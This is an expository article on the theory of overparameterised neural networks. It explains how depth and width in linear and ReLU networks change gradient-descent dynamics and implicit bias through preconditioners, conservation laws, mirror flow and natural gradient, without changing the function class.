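# Depth and width as parametrisations of the same function class: how they change where gradient descent ends up, and what this shows about overparameterisation

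## Networks that compute the same functions with different parameters

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training usually sets them by gradient descent, which calculates how the error on a set of examples (the loss) would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, but the user wants a function that also gives sensible outputs for new inputs. Many different settings of the weights can give the same function.

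In the smallest example, with one input and one output, the model y = wx has one weight and the model y = abx has two. Both can compute every multiple of x and nothing else. But if a and b both start at zero, gradient descent never moves them, because changing a has no effect while b is zero, and changing b has no effect while a is zero. The one-weight model does not get stuck at w = 0. The set of functions the models can compute cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for both.

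In suitable networks, extra depth or width changes the parameters but not the set of functions the network can compute. Studying these networks may help explain the old puzzle of why networks with far more parameters than training examples still generalise, meaning that they predict well on inputs outside the training set. In their lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) argue that in the cases they survey, architecture matters mostly because it fixes the map from weights to functions, and with it the geometry of the search. On the classical view, architecture matters because it limits which functions are available. Their conclusion rests on a handful of examples, most of them linear, but it gives a reason to study networks whose extra layers add no new functions.

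### When two linear networks have the same function class

The function class of a model is the set of all functions it can compute as its parameters vary. Its parametrisation is the map from parameter values to functions. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, write training as a map from parameters to functions followed by a map from functions to a loss. Rewriting y = wx as y = abx changes the first map but not the second.

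Linear networks make this separation easy to see. A linear network has no nonlinearity between its layers, so it simply multiplies the input x by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W₂ W₁ x

The depth N of a linear network is the number of weight matrices, so a depth-3 network has two hidden layers. The width of a hidden layer is the number of units in it. The product W_N ⋯ W₁, called the end-to-end matrix, alone determines the function the network computes. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) points out that the loss of a deep linear network equals the loss of a one-matrix model evaluated at the end-to-end matrix. If the deeper network trains faster, greater expressive power therefore cannot be the reason.

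This holds only if the hidden layers are wide enough. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the smallest dimension of the matrices being multiplied. A hidden layer of 10 units between 100 inputs and 100 outputs therefore restricts the network to matrices of rank 10 or less. The network can represent every matrix exactly when no hidden layer is narrower than the smaller of the input and output dimensions. If the input is smaller, every layer but the last can copy the input forward, and the last layer can apply the desired matrix. If the output is smaller, the first layer can apply the matrix and the remaining layers can copy the result forward. Trager and colleagues call networks that meet this condition "filling".

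For 100 inputs and 100 outputs the counts come out as follows, with biases left out.

| Linear network | Parameters | End-to-end matrices it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| One 100 × 100 matrix | 10,000 | all |
| Three matrices, hidden widths 100 | 30,000 | all |
| Two matrices, hidden width 200 | 40,000 | all |
| Two matrices, hidden width 10 | 2,000 | only those of rank 10 or less |

The last network can compute fewer functions than the others, so comparing it with them changes both the parametrisation and the function class. The other three differ only in parametrisation. Many different weight settings also give the same function in the three-matrix network, because replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. When all three matrices are invertible, the weights can move in 20,000 independent directions without changing the function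 to first order.

As at a = b = 0, gradient descent gets stuck when all the factors are zero. The gradient vanishes there whatever the data, even though the one-matrix model would have a clear direction of improvement. Trager and colleagues call such a point spurious because it comes from the parametrisation and doesn't correspond to a critical point in function space.

A linear network with a single output needs only one unit in its hidden layer to compute every linear function of its input, because the smaller of its input and output dimensions is one. Arora, Cohen and Hazan use this in their simplest case, where they replace a coefficient vector w with a vector times a scalar. This adds one parameter without changing the set of functions the model can compute.

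### Why the data do not settle the answer

Write θ for all the weights together and L for the loss. Gradient descent repeats the step

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Most of the theory treats gradient flow because it gives cleaner equations, and then asks how closely real steps follow it. For a factorised model, the chain rule turns the flow on the weights into a flow on the end-to-end matrix in which a preconditioner, a matrix that depends on the current weights, multiplies the ordinary gradient.

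None of this would matter much for prediction if the data picked out a single function. Often they do not. Take a linear model with two coefficients and one training example, input (1, 2) and output 5. The model fits the example whenever

β₁ + 2β₂ = 5

and so (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) all fit perfectly. For the new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 1 and 0. The example contains no information about which prediction is right, so something else has to choose.

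Gradient descent on β₁ and β₂, started from zero, converges to (1, 2). Every gradient is a multiple of the input vector (1, 2), so the coefficients stay on the line through the origin in that direction, which meets the set of solutions at one point. That point is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and Gerbelot and colleagues give the same argument for any least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations. If we keep the function class, data and loss but write β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂, and start all four new parameters at 0.01, gradient flow ends near (β₁, β₂) = (0.016, 2.49), with almost all the weight on the second coefficient.

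Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no penalty term in the loss favours them.

### Two kinds of surplus parameters

"Overparameterisation" has two meanings, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. In the statistical sense, a model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than the data determine. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) use this sense in *Deep learning*, where they compare the number of parameters with the number of examples. They conjecture that the bias of the training algorithm determines which of the models that fit the data is selected. They also remark that none of the results they review is an argument for depth itself.

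In the other sense of overparameterisation, a model has more parameters than its function class needs. Arora, Cohen and Hazan use this sense when they call a product of matrices an overparameterisation of one matrix. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) formalise it in *Optimization by Reparametrization*. They write the coefficients of a linear model as β = q(θ) and call the parametrisation redundant when different values of θ can give the same β.

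If a 100 × 100 matrix must be learned from 2,000 of its entries, a single matrix of 10,000 free parameters has more parameters than data points, but no more than it needs to represent every 100 × 100 matrix. The three-matrix network has 30,000 parameters, which is more than the data points and more than it needs to represent every such matrix. If all 10,000 entries are known exactly, the network still has 20,000 redundant parameters, but they can affect only how training reaches a perfect fit, not what the fitted network predicts. Redundant parameters can change the final function only to the extent that more than one function fits the data.

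### Filling in a matrix as a prediction task

Matrix completion, the problem of recovering a matrix from some of its entries, is the standard test case for these questions. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) treats it as an ordinary prediction problem, in which each entry of an unknown matrix is a data point, the observed entries form the training set, and the average error on the unobserved entries is the test error. In the paper's main experiments, the unknown matrix is 100 × 100 with rank 5 or 10, and every hidden layer has width 100, so the network can produce a matrix of any rank. A rank-5 matrix of this size has only 975 degrees of freedom. A learner biased towards low rank could therefore recover it from far fewer than 10,000 entries, but nothing in the function class provides that bias.

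Completing a 2 × 2 matrix shows why the parametrisation matters. If the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 2, ?, the rank-one completion has 4 as the missing entry. If gradient descent adjusts the four entries directly, the missing entry keeps its initial value, because it does not appear in the loss and its gradient is always zero. In a product W₂W₁, the missing entry is the bottom row of W₂ times the right-hand column of W₁. That row also helps to produce the known 2 at bottom left, and that column helps to produce the known 2 at top right. Fitting the known entries therefore generally changes the missing one too, though this does not establish whether it moves towards 4. *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) also describes this effect for networks of two or more layers.

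Matrix sensing generalises matrix completion. Each training example has a known measurement matrix A and one number, the sum of the unknown matrix's entries weighted by the entries of A. Completion is the special case where each A has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) measures generalisation on measurement matrices orthogonal to all those in the training set, about which the training numbers give no direct information. In completion, these matrices involve only the unobserved entries.

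### Fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks

For models with one output, the end-to-end matrix is a vector β, and researchers compare three ways of building it. A fully connected linear network multiplies unrestricted weight matrices. A diagonal linear network multiplies vectors entry by entry, so with three layers each coefficient is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢwᵢ. A convolutional linear network slides a filter around the input, wrapping from its end to its beginning, and passes the result to the next layer. Its last layer is an ordinary weight vector. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) covers all three.

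With 100 inputs, three layers and hidden widths of 100, the fully connected network has 20,100 parameters. The diagonal network has 300, and so does the convolutional one if its filters are as long as the input. All three can represent every linear function of the input, which requires only 100 parameters. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent nonetheless leads the fully connected and convolutional networks to different classifiers, under certain assumptions about convergence.

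Small changes to a parametrisation can change which functions a network can compute, so each parametrisation has to be checked before treating its function class as the same. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) also considers diagonal networks that use one vector u in every layer. With two layers the coefficients are uᵢ², so the network cannot represent linear functions with negative coefficients.

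### Why ordinary deep networks make a poor comparison

Practical networks put a nonlinearity between the layers, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At given widths, adding a layer to such a network increases the range of functions it can compute. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the dimension of the function class equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and hidden layers of width 100, now with biases, the dimension is 20,100 with one hidden layer and 30,100 with two. In the linear case it stays at 10,000 however many such layers are added. If the deeper ReLU network generalises better, the cause could be the new functions or the new parametrisation, and the experiment cannot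 separate them.

The restriction to given widths is necessary, because with unlimited width the function class stops growing at two hidden layers. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that a ReLU network with two hidden layers, if wide enough, can exactly reproduce a ReLU network of any depth. One hidden layer is not enough, since it cannot compute the largest of three numbers.

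This equality is of little use for experiments, because the widths can be enormous. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit two-hidden-layer network that computes the largest of N numbers. For N = 10, it has 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. Repeatedly taking the maximum of pairs computes the same function with four hidden layers of at most 15 units each. Smaller two-hidden-layer networks may exist, but *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) shows that they need a width of at least roughly N²/8. The shallow weights are also special. For most architectures, Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of deep networks whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can reproduce, at any width.

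A ReLU network allows a cleaner comparison, because replacing one of its weight matrices with a product of two does not change the function class if the layer between them is linear and wide enough.

### Start, path and endpoint

When two networks share a function class, their training can still differ in three places.

- **The start.** Random weights give random functions. If every entry of every matrix follows the same distribution, a product of three matrices does not have the same distribution as a single matrix. An experimenter can remove this difference by choosing factors whose product equals the starting point of the one-matrix model.
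- **The path.** From the same starting function, the two networks may pass through different functions, or through the same ones at different speeds.
- **The endpoint.** Among the functions that fit the data, the two may stop at different ones.

Two networks that compute the same functions can follow different training dynamics and still reach the same solution, so Vega and colleagues ask separately what trajectory β follows and which solution it reaches. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that in classification with a single output, gradient flow favours the same classifier in a fully connected linear network as in a plain linear model, although the dynamics differ. A gap in test error between two networks with the same function class shows that they ended at different functions, but not whether their starting functions or their training dynamics caused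 the gap.

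## How a factorisation changes each gradient step

Two networks that start from the same function can separate at the first gradient step, and the chain rule gives the difference exactly. As before, θ stands for the parameters and β = q(θ) for the coefficients that fix the function. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of q, with one row per coefficient and one column per parameter. A small parameter change dθ changes the coefficients by J dθ. The gradient with respect to θ is Jᵀ∇L(β), because each parameter affects the loss through every coefficient that depends on it. Under gradient flow, then,

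dθ/dt = −Jᵀ∇L(β)

dβ/dt = J dθ/dt = −J Jᵀ∇L(β)

Under gradient flow, a model trained directly on β moves at velocity −∇L(β). The factorised model moves at −J Jᵀ∇L(β), so J Jᵀ is the preconditioner. Because J Jᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, the loss still never rises. But J Jᵀ can speed up movement in some directions, slow it in others, and stop it completely in directions where the eigenvalue is zero.

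For y = abx, the coefficient is β = ab, the Jacobian is (b, a), and the preconditioner is the scalar a² + b². It is zero at a = b = 0, so training gets stuck there. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 both give y = x, but the preconditioner is 2 at the first and 4.25 at the second, so the current function alone does not determine the next step.

### What gradient flow keeps constant

A conservation law removes most of this ambiguity. In the model y = abx, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to β. The two weights then follow da/dt = −bg and db/dt = −ag, so a·da/dt = b·db/dt, and a² − b² keeps its starting value c throughout training. The preconditioner a² + b² therefore equals √(c² + 4β²), which depends only on c and the function. When c = 0, it is 2|β|.

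The same argument works for matrices. Write W for the end-to-end matrix and G for the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Layer j moves at

dWⱼ/dt = −(W_N ⋯ Wⱼ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wⱼ₋₁ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

Multiply the equation for layer j + 1 on the left by Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ, and the equation for layer j on the right by Wⱼᵀ. Both right-hand sides become −(W_N ⋯ Wⱼ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wⱼ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ, so

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ (dWⱼ₊₁/dt) = (dWⱼ/dt) Wⱼᵀ

Adding each side to its own transpose gives the time derivative of Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ on the left and of WⱼWⱼᵀ on the right. The difference Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data and the loss. Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022) point out in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* that this holds even when that value is not zero.

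An initialisation is balanced when the difference is zero for every pair of adjacent layers. All the layers then have the same non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions), and each of these is the Nth root of a singular value of W. Balance rules out a pair such as a = 2, b = 0.5, where a small layer offsets a large one. It still allows a rotation between layers, which changes the weights but not the function or the preconditioner. Layers that all start as the identity matrix are exactly balanced. Very small random weights are only approximately balanced, since the differences are of the order of the weights squared.

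This law holds for gradient flow, but the same network can obey a different one under another optimiser. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, derive balance equations for several other optimisers. One is sign gradient flow, which moves every weight at the same speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. They use it as a stand-in for Adam, which is common in practice. For y = abx with both weights positive, sign gradient flow conserves a − b instead of a² − b². The equations that follow therefore can't be used to predict how a network trained with Adam behaves.

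### The end-to-end equation

Under balance, the preconditioner of a deep linear network depends on the end-to-end matrix alone. Three layers are enough to see why. The product rule splits dW/dt into one term per layer, and the term from the first layer is

W₃W₂ (dW₁/dt) = −W₃W₂W₂ᵀW₃ᵀ G

Balance lets us replace W₂W₂ᵀ with W₃ᵀW₃, which turns the matrix in front of G into (W₃W₃ᵀ)². The same substitution turns WWᵀ into (W₃W₃ᵀ)³. The matrix in front of G is therefore (WWᵀ)^(2/3), and the individual layers have disappeared from it. In 2018 Arora and colleagues carried this through for every term and any depth:

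dW/dt = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/N) G (WᵀW)^((N−j)/N), summed over j = 1, …, N

For N = 1 this is ordinary gradient flow. For N = 2 it is −(WWᵀ)^(1/2) G − G (WᵀW)^(1/2).

The two-layer formula shows how an unobserved entry moves in matrix completion. Take a 2 × 2 problem where the top-left entry is known to be 1, both off-diagonal entries are known to be 2, and the bottom-right entry is missing. Suppose the current matrix W has top row 1, 0.5 and bottom row 0.5, 0.5. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, G is −1.5 in both off-diagonal places and 0 elsewhere. In a one-matrix model, the missing entry does not change. In the balanced two-layer network, multiplying by the square roots of WWᵀ and WᵀW mixes the entries of G, so the missing entry starts to rise at a rate of 1.5.

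More generally, Arora and colleagues show that the preconditioner separately scales the gradient's component along each pairing of a left and a right singular direction of W. For singular values σ and τ, the multiplier is the sum over j of σ^(2(N−j)/N) τ^(2(j−1)/N). The table gives the multipliers for a diagonal matrix W with entries 1 and 0.1, divided by N so that the first column stays at 1.

| Layers | Top-left entry of G | Off-diagonal entries | Bottom-right entry |
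|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.046 |
| Limit of many layers | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Gradient descent changes W faster along directions where W is already large than along those where it is small, and each added layer increases the difference. This makes the singular values grow unevenly in deep factorisations. The last row uses a limit studied by Cohen and colleagues, who treat the end-to-end equation as gradient flow in a curved space, where depth determines how the measure of distance varies from one matrix to another. After division by N, this geometry converges as N grows, although there is no infinitely deep factorisation to train.

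### One output

With a single output, W is a row vector w and the equation becomes much simpler. WWᵀ is then the number ‖w‖², and a positive power of WᵀW is a power of ‖w‖² times the projection onto w. Every term in the sum has the same overall size, ‖w‖^(2−2/N). In N − 1 of the terms the gradient g appears projected onto w, and in the remaining one it appears whole:

dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/N) [ g + (N−1) Pr_w(g) ]

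where Pr_w(g) is the part of g that lies along w.

With N = 3, w = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the projection of g onto w is (1, 0), so the bracket is (1, 1) + 2·(1, 0) = (3, 1). The factor in front is 1 because ‖w‖ = 1. The three-layer network therefore moves along −(3, 1), whereas a single layer would move along −(1, 1). If w is (0.1, 0) instead and the gradient is the same, the bracket is still (3, 1), but the factor in front is 0.1^(4/3), about 0.046, so the network moves at about −(0.139, 0.046).

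Depth therefore changes the step's direction by multiplying the part of the gradient along w by N relative to the part perpendicular to w. It also scales the whole step by a power of the length of w, which changes only its size. Arora and colleagues compare the first effect to momentum and the second to an adaptive learning rate. They do so because w is roughly the total movement so far when training starts near zero, so extra movement along w continues in a direction already taken. When training starts far from zero, the formula still holds but this interpretation does not, because w then mostly reflects the starting point. Whether these effects make training faster depends on the loss.

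### Why hidden width drops out

The end-to-end equation does not contain the hidden widths. So a balanced linear network with hidden layers of 1,000 units follows the same path, at the same speed, as one with the narrowest layers that can represent the same starting matrix.

When the network has a single output, balance makes the extra hidden units redundant. The last weight matrix W_N is then one row, so W_NᵀW_N has rank at most one. Balance makes this product equal to W_{N−1}W_{N−1}ᵀ, so W_{N−1} also has rank at most one, and the same argument applies to each layer down to the input. Each hidden layer therefore carries only one number per input, and each unit's activation is a fixed multiple of that number.

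Arora and colleagues checked this on a dataset of gas-sensor measurements, using 128 features to predict a numerical value for ethanol in 2,565 examples. They trained two- and three-layer linear networks with hidden widths of 1 and 100, using both squared and fourth-power errors. With two layers, these widths give 129 and 12,900 weights. They also trained a single-layer model with the preconditioned step coded explicitly. At each depth, the training curves for the two widths were nearly identical, and the single-layer model reproduced them closely.

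The agreement is good evidence that the equation holds with finite steps and starting weights that are only roughly balanced. However, the comparison covers only one regression task with small starting weights, and it measures training loss, not predictions on new inputs. Wide layers with random weights of ordinary size are not balanced, and in that case width can affect the path of gradient descent.

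### When the preconditioner comes from a convex function

A formula for each step does not by itself say where the steps lead. For one family of preconditioners it nearly does. Let F be a strictly convex function of β. Mirror flow is the equation

d/dt ∇F(β) = −∇L(β), or equivalently dβ/dt = −[∇²F(β)]⁻¹ ∇L(β)

where ∇²F is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Ordinary gradient flow is the case F(β) = ½‖β‖². In mirror flow, ∇F(β) keeps a running total of all the gradients so far. For a linear model every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so ∇F(β) can move only in the directions those inputs span. Together with the requirement to fit the data, that fixes the endpoint.

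In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and output 5, let β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂, with all four parameters starting at 0.01. The preconditioner is then diagonal with entries 2β₁ and 2β₂, and the matching F has gradient ½ log β, taken entry by entry. The logarithms therefore move in the direction (1, 2), so log β₂ grows twice as fast as log β₁. Both coefficients start at 0.0001. By the time the model fits the example, β₁ has grown by a factor of about 158 and β₂ by the square of that factor, which gives the earlier solution (0.016, 2.49).

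A parametrisation yields a mirror flow if J Jᵀ equals the inverse Hessian of a single convex function F of β along every path that training can take from the given start. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, found a condition that is easier to check. They call a parametrisation commuting if using gradient flow on θ to raise βᵢ alone for a time s, and then βⱼ alone for a time t, always leads to the same θ as doing so in the opposite order. They proved that a commuting parametrisation gives a mirror flow, as long as J has full row rank and a technical condition on the domain holds. F then depends on the parametrisation and the starting weights but not on the loss. They also proved that, conversely, every mirror flow can be produced by some commuting parametrisation.

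Updates to different coefficients commute in a diagonal network, where each coefficient has its own parameters, but not in a fully connected network, where coefficients share parameters. For example, if β is a vector times a scalar, raising β₁ also changes the scalar, which affects how easily β₂ moves, so the order of the updates matters. Li and colleagues proved that for matrix factorisations of the form UUᵀ, from some starting points and with a loss that may switch during training, gradient flow is not a mirror flow for any choice of F.

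### Mirror flow with a changed clock

For fully connected networks with one output, a small fix to the flow equation is enough. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) multiplies both sides by a positive number that depends on β. This changes how fast the model moves along its path but not the path itself. The endpoint also stays the same, provided the rescaled time does not stop early.

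Two layers show what the repair does. Under balance, the inverse of the preconditioner is

H(β) = (1/‖β‖) (I − ββᵀ/(2‖β‖²))

If H were the Hessian of some F, its derivatives would be third derivatives of F, which do not depend on the order of differentiation. The rate at which the bottom-right entry changes with β₁ would then have to equal the rate at which the bottom-left entry changes with β₂. At β = (1, 0) the first rate is −1 and the second is −½, so H is not a Hessian. After multiplication by √‖β‖, both rates are −½. That is only one test at one point, but the rescaled matrix is in fact the Hessian of F(β) = (2/3)‖β‖^(3/2) everywhere except at the origin, and so

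d/dt ∇F(β) = −‖β‖^(1/2) ∇L(β)

Azulay and colleagues assumed that training converges to a perfect fit. In October 2026 Vega and colleagues removed that assumption for convex losses that have a minimum. They proved that the flow exists for all time and converges to a minimiser, and that the excess loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t. They require the starting function to have a lower loss than β = 0, which keeps the path away from the origin, where F has no second derivative. About half of very small random starts meet this condition, since about half point downhill from zero.

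The two-layer calculation extends to any depth. Vega and colleagues show that the inverse Hessian of a function f(‖β‖) multiplies the part of a gradient along β by 1/f″ and the part perpendicular to β by ‖β‖/f′. The single-output equation requires the first multiplier to be N times the second. Solving for f′ gives ‖β‖^(1/N), so F is proportional to ‖β‖^(1+1/N), with a clock factor of ‖β‖^(1−1/N). For N = 3 and β = (1, 0), the multipliers are 3 and 1 and the clock factor is 1, which matches the (3, 1) in the worked example.

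### Why no penalty term has the same effect

This seems at first to contradict another result from 2018. Arora and colleagues proved that for more than two layers and one output, no function of w has the preconditioned step as its gradient. They assume only that the gradient of the original loss is continuous near w = 0 and nonzero there. Adding a regulariser (a penalty term) to the loss therefore cannot make ordinary gradient descent on one layer take the steps of a deeper network.

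The proof uses the fact that a gradient field integrates to zero around any closed loop. It integrates the preconditioned step around a loop made of two half-circles about the origin and the straight segments that join them. For a loss with constant gradient, the integral is a positive number times (N−1)(N−2)/(3N−2), which is zero for one or two layers and positive for every greater depth. Any smooth loss has a nearly constant gradient close to the origin, so with three or more layers the integral around a small enough loop is also positive.

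With two layers and a linear loss, L(w) = u·w, the preconditioned step is exactly the gradient of ‖w‖L(w), so the theorem needs further assumptions to cover two-layer networks.

The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to gradient descent. A penalty changes only the function being minimised, whereas time-warped mirror flow keeps the original loss and changes the rule for turning a gradient into a step, through the Hessian of F and the clock factor. A vector field that is not the gradient of any function in flat geometry can still be a rescaled gradient flow in a curved one. Vega and colleagues reconcile the results in this way for two layers. The formula for F at general depth extends the reconciliation to three or more layers, where the 2018 theorem applies in full.

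The theorem rules out only a penalty that would reproduce every step. Some function, such as a norm, could still pick out the endpoint among all the solutions that fit the data, and for these networks the mirror-flow description supplies one.

### An optimiser that ignores the parametrisation

If the parametrisation matters only through J Jᵀ, an optimiser that cancels J Jᵀ should make the choice of parametrisation irrelevant. Natural gradient descent is designed to do this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix M, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the model's output probabilities.

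Suppose θ = P(φ) is an invertible change of variables with Jacobian K. In the new variables the gradient is Kᵀ∇L(θ) and the Fisher matrix is KᵀMK. Natural gradient flow then gives

dφ/dt = −(KᵀMK)⁻¹ Kᵀ∇L(θ) = −K⁻¹M⁻¹∇L(θ)

and so dθ/dt = K dφ/dt = −M⁻¹∇L(θ), which no longer contains K. If we write w = 2c, for example, ordinary gradient flow on c moves w four times as fast as before. Natural gradient flow moves w at the same speed, because the Fisher matrix also grows by a factor of four. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) contains a proof along these lines, which requires both K and the Fisher matrix to be invertible. With finite steps the invariance is only approximate.

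A factorisation is not an invertible change of variables. In y = abx the Fisher matrix is two by two but has rank one, because raising a and lowering b in the right proportion leaves the function unchanged. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and many parameter steps satisfy the natural gradient equation. These steps all change ab by the same amount, so the function follows the same path as it would with a single weight w = ab, unless a and b are both zero. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) gives general conditions for this invariance. Broadly, the set of functions must be smooth near the current one, and the parameters must be able to move the function in every direction that the set allows.

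Too few data cause a more serious problem. With the single example (1, 2), a Fisher matrix computed from the training data measures only changes in β₁ + 2β₂. The usual remedy is the pseudoinverse, which chooses the shortest parameter step that satisfies the equation, but which step is shortest depends on the choice of parameters. If the method updates β₁ and β₂ directly, starting from zero, it ends at (1, 2). If it updates the factors uᵢ and vᵢ, starting from 0.01, each step is a positive multiple of the ordinary gradient step, so it ends at (0.016, 2.49), as gradient flow on the factors does. With redundant parameters, the function's path here stays invariant unless the data also leave the function undetermined.

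A Fisher matrix averaged over many more inputs avoids the problem, and *Depth Without the Magic* tests that version. The task was classification with 1,000 features, of which only 20 affected the label. Gradient descent on two- and three-layer diagonal networks reached up to 90 per cent test accuracy with fewer training examples than features. Natural gradient descent did worse, even with the Fisher matrix averaged over a much larger sample. The preconditioner from the factorisation therefore helped on this task. But the task was sparse by design, which suits diagonal networks, and natural gradient descent has its own biases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the parametrisation.

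## Where training ends with a single output

The convex function F that defines a mirror flow determines where training ends, and F depends on how the layers are connected. Fully connected, convolutional and diagonal networks can therefore learn different functions, even with the same depth and data.

### Fully connected networks in regression

In a least-squares problem with more coefficients than examples, some changes to the coefficient vector β are perpendicular to every training input, so they leave the training predictions unchanged. Let P(β) be the part of β in those directions. The minimum-norm solution β* is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. It has P(β*) = 0, and every other perfect fit is β* plus a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs.

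Gradient flow on β itself never changes P(β), so a one-layer model that starts at β₀ ends at β* + P(β₀). With N balanced layers, F is proportional to ‖β‖^(1+1/N), and the quantity that stays constant is

P(β) / ‖β‖^(1−1/N)

If β grows during training, as it does when it starts small, P(β) must grow too. The preconditioner adds movement along β, which enlarges every part of β, including the part the data contain no information about.

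Vega and colleagues solve the two-layer case in closed form. The endpoint is β* + cP(β₀), where

c² = (‖P(β₀)‖² + √(‖P(β₀)‖⁴ + 4‖β₀‖²‖β*‖²)) / (2‖β₀‖²)

The one-layer and two-layer models therefore end on the same line through β*, usually at different points. They end at the same point if P(β₀) = 0.

Suppose the only training example has input (1, 0) and output 1. Fitting it requires β₁ = 1 and leaves β₂ free, so β* = (1, 0). Both models start at (0.1, 0.1). In the one-layer model, β₂ never moves, and training ends at (1, 0.10). In the model with two balanced layers, ‖P(β₀)‖² = 0.01 and ‖β₀‖² = 0.02, so c² = (0.01 + √0.0801)/0.04 ≈ 7.33 and c ≈ 2.71. Training ends at about (1, 0.27). For the new input (0, 1), the two models predict 0.10 and 0.27, although they started as the same function and fit the same data.

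Solving the conservation law numerically gives the final value of β₂ for other depths and smaller starts.

| Starting point | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.386 | 0.694 |
| (0.001, 0.001) | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.391 |
| (0.000001, 0.000001) | 0.000001 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.187 |

The values in every column tend to zero, the minimum-norm value. If we multiply the starting point by a small number s, the conserved quantity is multiplied by s^(1/N), which goes to zero with s at any fixed depth. Vega and colleagues give the closed form only for two layers, but their convergence theorem applies to any F that meets its conditions, including ‖β‖^(1+1/N). The starting point must again have a lower loss than β = 0.

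As the start shrinks, the endpoint approaches β* much more slowly in deep networks. As N goes to infinity, the conserved quantity becomes P(β)/‖β‖, which does not depend on the size of the start, and training from any small positive start on the diagonal would end near (1, 1). The order of the limits therefore matters. A network of any fixed depth ends close to β* if its start is small enough, but for any fixed start, a deep enough network ends well away from β*.

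This comparison holds the starting function fixed. In a balanced network each layer has size ‖β₀‖^(1/N), so for a given starting direction the conserved quantity is proportional to the size of a single layer. If every layer instead starts at size 0.1 and β₀ points along the diagonal, β₂ ends near 0.07 at every depth. Whether networks of different depths end at different points therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter starts them with the same function or the same layer sizes.

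### Classification

In classification, the labels y are +1 or −1, and the sign of β·x gives the predicted label. With the exponential loss, each example contributes exp(−yβ·x). If some linear function classifies every example correctly, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling towards zero as β grows. Training therefore converges to a direction for β rather than a finite value.

For a one-layer model, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is the direction of the ℓ₂ maximum-margin classifier, the shortest β with yβ·x ≥ 1 for every example. Of all the boundaries through the origin that separate the classes, this classifier's boundary is the farthest from its nearest training point.

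Gunasekar and colleagues extended this to deeper networks by asking first where the weights go. In all the linear networks considered here, multiplying every weight by c multiplies β by c^N. For such networks, they proved that the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yβ·x ≥ 1 for every example

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared weights. A stationary point is one where no small permitted change lowers the objective to first order. To see what this means for the function, we can ask how small ‖θ‖² can be for a given β.

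In a fully connected network with N layers, the sum of squared weights needed to produce β is smallest when every layer has norm ‖β‖^(1/N). That sum is N‖β‖^(2/N), which increases with ‖β‖ for every N. Minimising it subject to the margin constraints therefore gives the ℓ₂ maximum-margin classifier, regardless of depth.

In a diagonal network with N layers, each coefficient βᵢ is the product of its own N factors. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all have the same magnitude, and it then equals N|βᵢ|^(2/N). With two layers, the total over all coefficients is 2Σ|βᵢ|, twice the ℓ₁ norm. With more layers, the exponent falls below one, and the penalty favours sparse vectors (those with few non-zero entries) more strongly.

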